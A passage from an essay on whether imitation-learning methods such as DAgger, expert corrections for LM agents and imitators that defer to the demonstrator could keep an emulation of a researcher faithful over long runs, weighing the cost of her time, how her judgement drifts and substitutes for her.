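DAgger also treats every disagreement as equally serious. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the danger with a car on a road next to a cliff. Once a learner has driven straight off the cliff, it can easily imitate the expert, who would also keep the wheel straight from then on. Similarly, an emulation could ruin its notebook so badly in session 1 that the original would write only "start again with another problem" in every later session. If the emulation wrote the same in those 199 sessions, the run would be worthless even though the emulation disagreed with her in only 0.5 per cent of sessions.

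Their alternative, AggreVaTe, measures the cost of an action directly. The learner acts until a random time and tries one action, then the expert takes over until the end. The learner trains on the cost of everything that follows, so it learns to avoid actions that lead to high costs even with the expert in control. In the research loop this would need an agreed measure of cost, and the original researcher might have to work for 199 sessions to produce one training example.

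AggreVaTe can also teach the learner to choose actions that only the expert could follow through on. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short, narrow road that the expert can drive safely and a longer road that the learner could manage. Since the expert does best on the short road, the learner will choose it and eventually fall off. Likewise, an emulation might choose a delicate proof because the original researcher could have finished it.

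### Switching from student to expert

Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language-model agents, which work through a task over many turns and use tools such as a search engine or a command line. The learner is usually a small model, called the student, and the expert is a stronger one, often called the teacher.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, trained agents to fix software bugs. A student model starts each task, and an expert model takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes it. The expert sees the full history, with no indication that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it.

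They first checked that covariate shift happens in such agents. They ran students trained by plain imitation many times on ten tasks, converted the histories into numerical representations, and compared them with the expert's. The distance between the students' and the expert's representations dipped slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then rose more slowly.

They measured the benefit of corrections on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that decide whether a fix works. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs solved 39.0 per cent of the tasks. That was 23 more tasks, or 13 per cent more, than after training on 2,000 complete expert runs. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the relative gain was 14 per cent.

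The student's performance depended heavily on which parts of the data it learned from. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs that passed the tests, and trained only on the turns the expert wrote. When they also trained the larger student on its own turns, it solved 31.8 per cent of the tasks, barely more than the 31.2 per cent it had solved before this training. Leaving in the few successful runs with long repetitive loops reduced its best score from 40.0 to 36.4 per cent, so passing the tests was not enough to make a run good training data.

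After the switch, the expert's actions determine which situations come next, so the data only partly follow the student's own path. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee is not known to hold for their method.

### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, chosen at random, and the teacher provided a label whichever acted. They ran five rounds of 512 tasks, with the teacher acting in all turns in the first round, 80 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the other three. The students were versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

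The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved. Li and colleagues used 466 of the 500 tasks because the rest would not run on their system. In on-policy distillation, the student works alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the text the student wrote.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
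| Plain imitation of the teacher | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat plain imitation by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger, or about 20 and 30 more tasks. If we treat the results as independent samples of tasks, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points. Testing both methods on the same tasks probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the smaller gain is still not far above what chance could produce.

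The amount of data differed too. Plain imitation used the 684 teacher runs that had passed the tests, while mixing used up to 2,560 runs, which only had to end with a valid submission. In a separate comparison on 100 of the tasks, with matched amounts of data, the smaller student reached 26 per cent with mixing, while with plain imitation it peaked at 20 per cent and then fell to 19.

For an emulation, how closely the student resembles the teacher matters more than how many bugs it fixes. Li and colleagues measured this resemblance by letting the smaller student work alone and computing its average KL divergence from the teacher on the text the student produced. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 as training data increased, then rose to about 0.126. With mixing, it stayed near 0.10. This is direct evidence that training on partly self-generated histories can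 keep a language model closer to its teacher when it works alone.

The teacher's large share of the turns limits what this shows about long runs. When the teacher takes 60 per cent of the turns, the student acts for fewer than two turns in a row on average, so the training data contain few of the long departures that are a concern in a 200-session run. DAgger's guarantee does not cover this schedule, because the teacher's share never goes to zero. If a laboratory copied the schedule, the original researcher would have to write about 120 of the 200 entries in each run herself, then say what she would have written in the other 80.

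### The benchmark and the cost of the teacher

SWE-bench Verified has known faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests or descriptions, and some of the tests rejected correct fixes. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could also reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, is now labelled "Flawed".

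These faults distort the scores more than they distort the differences between training methods. A test that wrongly rejects a fix rejects it regardless of how the student learned to write it, and the students in each column of the table started from the same model. But all of these students are weak at the task. OpenAI reports that the best score at the time of its audit was 80.9 per cent. Corrections may help a much stronger student less, or in other ways.

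*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested a similar method on other benchmarks and counted the cost of the teacher's work, which earlier studies had often left out. The student starts, and the teacher takes over at a random turn but may stop after a few. On command-line tasks, three teacher turns raised the student's score by 7.8 points more than one turn did, to within a point of its score when the teacher finished the task. The student also scored 5.4 points higher than the best student trained only on complete demonstrations, at about a sixth of the teacher cost. The savings were much smaller on questions that required searching Wikipedia, and on tasks in a simulated household the advantage over training on more demonstrations was within the margin of error.

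A few turns from the teacher can show how it recovers, while a single turn shows only what it would do next. The laboratory might likewise learn more from asking the original researcher to continue one notebook for three sessions than from asking for one entry in each of three notebooks. The analogy is loose, because a turn in these tasks may be a single search or command, while a session of research can take a day.

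*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also reports that consulting the teacher only about runs the student had failed cut the teacher's cost by 30 to 42 per cent, with little loss of accuracy. This requires a reliable way to identify failed runs.

### Why a model is easier to consult than a researcher

In all these studies of language agents, the expert is another model that answers whenever the experimenters ask. At 30 turns per run, the teacher in the study by Li and colleagues would have supplied about 77,000 labels, and the experimenters could have generated more. The original researcher, however, has other work to do and may take a day to give each answer.

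A model's weights also stay the same throughout labeling, so it is the fixed expert that the theory assumes. The researcher, however, learns from the notebooks she reads. By the fifth round she may handle a failing approach differently than in the first, so her earlier and later answers would reflect somewhat different policies.

Tests make the process easier still, because the experimenters can use them to choose which corrected runs to keep and to check whether the trained student has improved. The laboratory has no test for whether the original researcher would have spent another month on a line of research.

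Lauffer and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended to human experts, but their experiments used only models. In the kart experiment, a person corrected the learner at every step, though steering takes almost no effort and anyone watching could see when the kart fell off the track.

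## Whether the original could supply enough corrections

Ross and colleagues represent DAgger's expert as a function that takes a situation and returns an action. A living researcher fits that description poorly, partly because she can honestly answer the same query in several ways.

### What her answer means

Suppose the laboratory shows the original researcher the notebook as it stood before session 15 and asks, "What would you write next if these were your notes?" In the last entry, the emulation wrote that contrast pairs fail, although it had not tried them.

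If the researcher takes the question literally, she continues in good faith as though the notes were her own. She writes that a method will fail only after an hour of work, so if the verdict on contrast pairs were hers, it would very probably be right. She therefore plans something else. Training on her answer teaches the emulation to build on its own verdicts, including unsupported ones.

She might instead notice that the notebook contains no test of contrast pairs and correct the line to say that somebody has to run one. The emulation then learns to look for support before it relies on an entry, which makes it more dependable but also more suspicious of its notes than she is of hers.

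She might also discard the notebook and write that she would start again from the problem statement. That can be excellent advice for one notebook, but the emulation has to learn from a few examples which notebooks to discard. If it learns the habit too broadly and starts again in one session out of 20, more or less at random, work that needs 60 uninterrupted sessions would take about 414 sessions on average.

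If nobody tells the researcher how to interpret the question, she may answer in good faith one day and correct a line another day. The trained emulation will do each about as often as she did, but those frequencies will result from the vague question rather than her habits as a researcher.

The laboratory could tell the original researcher that an emulation wrote the notes, but it would then have to tell the emulation too, at the start of every session. Otherwise her distrust will depend on a fact the emulation doesn't have, and the emulation will learn how often she distrusts an entry but not which entries to distrust. Reading the notes in good faith suits a laboratory that wants to know what she would do if she woke up to them with no memory of writing them, but one that mainly wants a sound result should ask her for corrections.

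### The hours she has

Suppose, for illustration, that each query takes the original an hour to answer and she gives the laboratory five hours a week for 50 weeks a year. She then provides 250 labels a year. If the emulation runs 1,000 sessions a day, it produces 365,000 sessions a year, and she labels one in 1,460 of them. With 200 sessions to a run, she answers about one query for every seven runs.

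In an hour, she could read a short notebook and say what she would do next. A full session's work might take her a day, and at eight hours a query she would provide only 31 labels a year. Even the short answer takes longer as the notebook grows, because she has more to read. The table assumes that each notebook entry is 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), that she reads 250 words a minute, and that she needs half an hour to think and write.

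| Entries in the notebook | Time to read | Time for one query | Queries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 250 |
| 50 | 2.5 hours | 3 hours | 83 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 5.5 hours | 45 |
| 200 | 10 hours | 10.5 hours | 24 |

She can therefore say least about the long notebooks, where compounding error would show up. Nobody reads technical notes with full attention at 250 words a minute, so these reading times are probably too short.

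DAgger in its basic form requires a label for every session in every run it trains on. Training the racing kart took about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of steering. At one label an hour, the original researcher would need 60 years to supply as many.

Although only a tiny fraction of sessions would be labelled, 250 randomly chosen queries would measure the emulation's rate of disagreement with the original quite well, just as an opinion poll can measure a population's views from a small sample. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. Learning from the disagreements is harder when they are rare. At a rate of 1 per cent, a year of random queries would turn up two or three sessions in which she would have done something else, and the rest would confirm what the emulation already does.

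The laboratory could also decide how often it wants her to check the work, and run only as many sessions as her time allows. For example, one query every 20 sessions would mean ten queries per run. At an hour per query, her 250 hours a year would limit the laboratory to 25 runs instead of 1,825. At the reading times in the table, the limit would be only about four runs.

### Letting the original decide when to step in

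Robotics has faced this problem for longer, because people who correct robots also get tired. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the expert decides when to intervene. They watch the learner drive, take the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, bring the car back to safety, and return control. The learner trains on the expert's actions during these recoveries and on an initial set of ordinary demonstrations.

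Kelly and colleagues argue that this gives better labels as well as more relevant ones. In DAgger, the car may carry out a person's corrections only some of the time, or never. People steer partly by feeling the car respond, so they steer worse without that response. In the simulated driving task, where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles, ordinary DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner took over more of the driving. Kelly and colleagues suspect the human labels had got worse.

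Each method started from the same 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. The human-gated version learned faster and more steadily. In a short test with a real car and simulated obstacles, it had no collisions and never left the road, while DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The human-gated version's steering was also 21 per cent closer to the human's than DAgger's was, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Kelly and colleagues caution that the real car was driven too little for the comparison to be statistically meaningful.

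In the research equivalent, the original would take over a run when she saw it going wrong and continue the notebook herself until it was sound again. Her entries would affect the run, since the next session would start from them. But the driver in the experiment watched the road the whole time. Human gating reduces the number of corrections but not the amount of watching. At 1,000 sessions a day, the original would have to read a million tokens a day.

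Kelly and colleagues also state in a footnote that the method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to danger. A driver sees the edge of the road approaching, but if the emulation adopts a bad definition in session 5, the original may find it reasonable that week and see what is wrong with it only months later.

### Letting the emulation decide when to ask

The alternative is to have software monitor the emulation and call her only when an error seems likely. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews several such methods. Zhang and Cho train a second predictor to estimate the learner's error, and query the expert when the estimate passes a threshold. Menda and colleagues train several copies of the learner and defer to the expert when the copies disagree too much. Brown and colleagues have the learner ask about the situations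 where its potential loss is greatest. According to the review, all these methods need few labels for the performance they reach, although Menda and colleagues' method queries the expert much more than Zhang and Cho's does.

Kelly and colleagues tested how well disagreement between copies predicts danger. They recorded this disagreement, which they call doubt, each time the human driver took over, and set a threshold from the last quarter of these records. Simulated cars that started in situations below the threshold had one-twelfth the collision rate of cars that started above it, and left the road one-twentieth as often. The learner's doubt therefore helped predict danger, at least when steering around parked cars.

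Interruptions are also a burden on the expert. Hoque and colleagues start querying when the estimated error passes a high threshold and stop only when it falls below a lower one, which leads to more queries in total but fewer separate interruptions. This suits a researcher unusually well, because she spends most of her time reading the notebook. With 100 entries, three separate queries take 16.5 hours by the table above, but only 6.5 hours if she reads the notebook once and answers for three sessions in a row. *ThriftyDAgger (2021)* includes a budget in its rule for when to ask, which is based on how novel and how risky a situation appears.

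Theory suggests that a learner could need far fewer labels if it chose when to ask. Cohen and colleagues compare two results for learners that imitate an almost deterministic expert over runs of length T, with an error rate of ε. A learner that watches complete runs needs on the order of T³/ε labels, while one that chooses when to ask needs on the order of T log(T³/ε). For T = 200 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 800 million labels against about 4,100. Even 4,100 labels would take 16 years of the original's hours, and the result assumes that the learner's policy class contains her policy and is not too complex.

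### An imitator that defers when its models disagree

Most of this work assumes that the learner can restart from the same place as often as it likes. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption, using the example of a sales representative who can't reset a client relationship after a bad email. Anyone can copy and restore the emulation's notebook file, but not the original's memory or a computing budget that an experiment has used up.

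Their imitator keeps a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, each with a weight that reflects how well it has predicted her so far. At each step, the imitator considers only the few policies with the most weight. It takes each available action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

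Suppose the imitator is left with two models of the original researcher. One predicts that she will begin with theory in 60 per cent of runs, with experiments in 30 per cent, and by rewriting the question in 10 per cent. The other predicts 50, 45 and 5 per cent. The lower predictions for each option are 50, 30 and 5 per cent, which add up to 85 per cent, so the imitator hands the decision to her in the remaining 15 per cent of cases. If both models made the same predictions, it would never ask her.

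If the true policy is among the top models, the imitator is never more likely to choose a given entry on its own than the original researcher would be to write it. The imitator asks her to write the entry with probability θ. Counting the entries she writes when asked, each entry is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if she wrote them all, so an entry she would never write has probability zero.

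The main theorem limits the queries. Let |A| be the number of available actions, w the weight that the true policy has at the start, and α a setting that controls how many models count as top models (a smaller α includes more). Then, over an endless run,

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because the right-hand side is finite, the imitator can't keep querying at a constant rate forever, but the total number of queries can still grow without limit. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum, while the expected number of queries would reach about 1,200 after 365,000 sessions and keep growing. A second theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α/w that the true policy stays among the top models throughout.

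With realistic numbers, the bound is too large to be informative. Suppose there are only ten kinds of entry and a million equally weighted policies, and the laboratory wants 95 per cent confidence that the true policy stays in the top set. The bound is then about 2 × 10³⁰, but the sum of cubes over 365,000 sessions can never exceed 365,000 anyway. Cohen and colleagues call their bounds' dependence on w a weakness, and suggest that starting with a period of pure demonstration could greatly increase the true policy's weight.

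In a toy example, the imitator performs far better than the theorem guarantees. It learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients by imitating the employee who knows their tastes. There are about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it averaged 487 queries per run, and no client ever left. It queried on 1.5 per cent of all steps, or about 4 per cent of those on which a client wanted a restaurant. Most steps required no decision.

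At a query rate of 4 per cent, an emulation running 1,000 sessions a day would send the original 40 queries a day. The rate falls as the imitator learns, but it learns only from her answers, and she gives about one per working day. Sessions waiting for her cannot continue, because deferring means she chooses what happens next. A laboratory that kept to the rule would have to run far fewer sessions.

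Cohen and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the imitator's runs to the demonstrator's grows no faster than t to the power ⅔, so the divergence per step goes to zero. They show that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator. Because of the direction of the divergence, there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would. This protects against moves the original would never make, but does less to preserve her rare good ones.

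All of this requires the list of policies to contain the true one, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible, and someone has to guess w to set α. The two results about events also require fairness, meaning that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action the same way regardless of who took it.

### Whether doubt reveals a self-delusion

A method that asks the original only when it is uncertain what she would do can miss a mistake made without that uncertainty. In session 14, a well-trained emulation correctly predicts that the original writes off 56 per cent of approaches like contrast pairs. Any number of separately trained copies would give the same figure. The lowest probabilities any copy gives to her writing the approach off and to her keeping it are then 56 and 44 per cent, which add up to 100, so the imitator never asks. In session 15 the copies again give the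 same figure, this time a 96 per cent chance that contrast pairs will fail.

Disagreement between models measures how much is left to learn about her policy. Here nothing is left to learn, but the hour of work she would have done before writing the verdict is missing.

The laboratory could instead use the emulation's uncertainty about its own next entry as the signal. A choice between 56 and 44 per cent has an entropy of 0.99 bits, almost the maximum for two options, so the signal would go off in session 14. But it would be stronger, at 1.3 bits, when the emulation's probabilities of choosing theory, experiments or rewriting the question exactly matched the original's proportions and nothing needed correcting. The laboratory would also have to measure the uncertainty before the emulation wrote its verdict, because the uncertainty is gone afterwards.

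Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids one form of self-delusion. It updates its beliefs about the demonstrator only on actions that she chose, so if it writes off many approaches, it won't infer from this that she tends to do the same. But this doesn't address the hidden facts. Later experiments will bear out 96 per cent of her verdicts but only 60 per cent of the emulation's, so the environment reacts differently to the same entry depending on who wrote it. The fairness condition excludes such environments. The theorems about how often the imitator asks and how closely it predicts her still hold, but those about how events unfold don't.

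Marking each entry's source would work better here than measuring doubt. The laboratory wouldn't need the original for contrast pairs, because a technician could run the test.

### When the original changes

The original researcher will spend 250 hours a year reading the emulation's prose, which is meant to sound like her, and some of its ideas will be good. After a few years, the two may agree more often partly because she has become more like the emulation. Kelly and colleagues warn of a similar effect in driving, where people who share control with a machine adapt to it, and the machine may then learn to drive quite differently from how they would alone.

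Researchers always change when they read other people's work, and the original is no less herself for it, but the standard for correcting the emulation still moves when she changes. The laboratory could measure how far. Before the project starts, she would answer queries about two sets of notebooks, one on the emulation's topic and one on topics it will never work on. She would answer the same queries again two years later. If her answers have changed much more on the emulation's topic, reading its notes is a likely cause, but so is thinking hard about one problem for two years.

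She would change even without the emulation. If her answers changed in 5 per cent of situations each year, about 23 per cent of her five-year-old labels would no longer match what she would say. The laboratory could drop old labels, but keeping only those from the last two years would leave it with at most 500. Or it could date every label and train the emulation to write as she would have written in a given year. This would keep all the data and make it clear that the target is the researcher as she was at a particular time.

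The theory in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* allows the demonstrator's policy to change, as long as the change depends on the recorded history. If the researcher works differently after talking with a colleague or having a child, the notebook doesn't include the cause, so the change looks random to the imitator.

### When the work goes beyond her

Suppose the emulation finds a route through a branch of mathematics that the original researcher never studied. If asked what she would write next, she would say that she would stop and spend three weeks with a textbook. That answer is a good label for an emulation of her, and training on it would teach the emulation to stop too.

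The theory itself has the same limit. Recoverability measures how much worse the result is if she takes over after an entry, so a correct entry that she can't follow counts as a serious mistake. Her corrections therefore hold an emulation back more the further it surpasses her.

Someone who wants fidelity should accept this, since it is what fidelity means, but if the goal is results, other judges can do part of the work. A proof assistant can check a proof whether or not anyone understands it, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found, particularly if an experiment would show it to be wrong. It is less clear that they can recognise a good question or a good definition in a field they don't know.

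### Substitutes for the original

The original may also leave, lose interest or die. DAgger then has no expert, and the laboratory has only her records and the labels she already gave. Having her answer queries in advance wouldn't solve this, because nobody knows at that point which notebooks later versions of the emulation will produce. Training a model on her old answers to supply new ones wouldn't solve it either, because that model would be another emulation of her, with no information about her that the first couldn't have learned from the same data.

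Colleagues are the natural replacement. They can find false statements as well as she could, and after years of working with her they may predict her decisions better than a model does. The laboratory could test their predictions while she is available by giving them notebooks she has already answered. If she agrees with her own earlier answers 70 per cent of the time and a close colleague does so 50 per cent of the time, the colleague is a useful but imperfect source of corrections.

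Asking colleagues what *they* would do is easier, but if ten of them each gave as many hours as she does, 91 per cent of the new labels would come from other people. The result would be an emulation of a research group, trained partly on her early papers. It may be a better researcher than an emulation of her, and the safety argument that imitated humans are unlikely to cause a catastrophe would apply to it just as well. But it could no longer be judged by what she would have done, and no single person could say whether it had drifted.

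A second model can provide as many labels as the laboratory will pay for. If it is a stronger general model, DAgger will make the emulation resemble that model, as it did in the experiments on fixing software bugs. If it is trained on her records, it will probably share the first model's errors where those records are sparse. It would be more useful as her assistant. It could look for claims without logs, send her the few notebooks in which something seems wrong, and shorten a 100-entry notebook to two pages, which would cut her reading from five hours to a few minutes. But the summary might leave out the line she would have corrected.

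### How often people step in today

Researchers at AI companies already supervise agents every day, though these agents aren't meant to resemble anyone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often the company's researchers had to step in. An AI agent judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

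If the same were true of the emulation's sessions, 1,000 sessions a day would need more than 500 interventions a day. The comparison is rough. An intervention may be a single sentence from someone who knows the task, while a query takes at least an hour. Those researchers had also chosen the task and knew what they wanted from it, so they could notice errors much faster than the original could by reading a stranger's notebook. And they were correcting agents to make a task succeed, whereas an agent can succeed without doing the task as the researcher would have.

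Agents are improving quickly. A follow-up report from November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13 per cent in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as the news site Infobae notes in its account of the report, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code that serves finished models.

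An emulation of a particular researcher is supposed to add that person's judgement about what to work on, and OpenAI's researchers rarely delegate that decision. In the September data, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. According to Infobae, the researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, credited people with every central idea they named. By November, some of them described developing ideas for the next version in conversation with an agent, and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. If people lose that lead, companies will have less reason to want a copy of a particular person's judgement, and it will be harder to find a person who can correct the copy.

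### Shorter runs from her own writing

The laboratory could also reduce the need for corrections by keeping each notebook short. The emulation would work for 20 sessions and stop. The original would read the 20 entries, which takes about an hour, and write a page in her own words about what she now believes and what to try next. The next run would start from her page, and the old notebook would go into an archive that the emulation does not read.

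In the earlier illustration, an emulation that never gets back on course loses about 114 of 200 sessions. Splitting the work into ten runs of 20 sessions cuts the loss to about 20, if her page always puts the work back on course. If the emulation has a 20 per cent chance of getting back on course in each session, restarts only cut the loss from about 9 sessions to about 8. Restarts therefore help most where the emulation can't recover by itself, as in conceptual work, but they depend on her noticing what went wrong. The bad definition, the false claim about the probe and the untested verdict on contrast pairs all entered the notebook within the first 14 sessions. All three would therefore be there at the first restart, and she might copy any of them onto her page.

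If each restart takes her an hour and a half, a project of 200 sessions with ten restarts takes 15 hours of her time. Her 250 hours a year would therefore support 16 such projects, or 3,200 sessions, which is about 1 per cent of what the emulation could run. The laboratory could use the remaining capacity to start 50 runs from the same page and show her only the few results supported by a proof assistant, a repeated experiment or a majority of the runs.

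If she has no time to make corrections, or has died, each run can start from her published papers instead. Nothing then carries over from one run to the next, including errors. A year of 365,000 sessions becomes 18,250 separate investigations, each at most 20 sessions away from something she wrote.

Much useful research fits into 20 sessions, including most replications, many experiments and the search for a counterexample to a stated conjecture. A long proof might fit if the original can split it into lemmas. The method loses work that looks unpromising for its first 40 sessions, because the original would probably not put it on her page. It also loses ideas whose development she can't follow in an hour. If the emulation spent three months building a new set of concepts for what a model has "worked out internally", she could carry forward on her page only the part she had understood.
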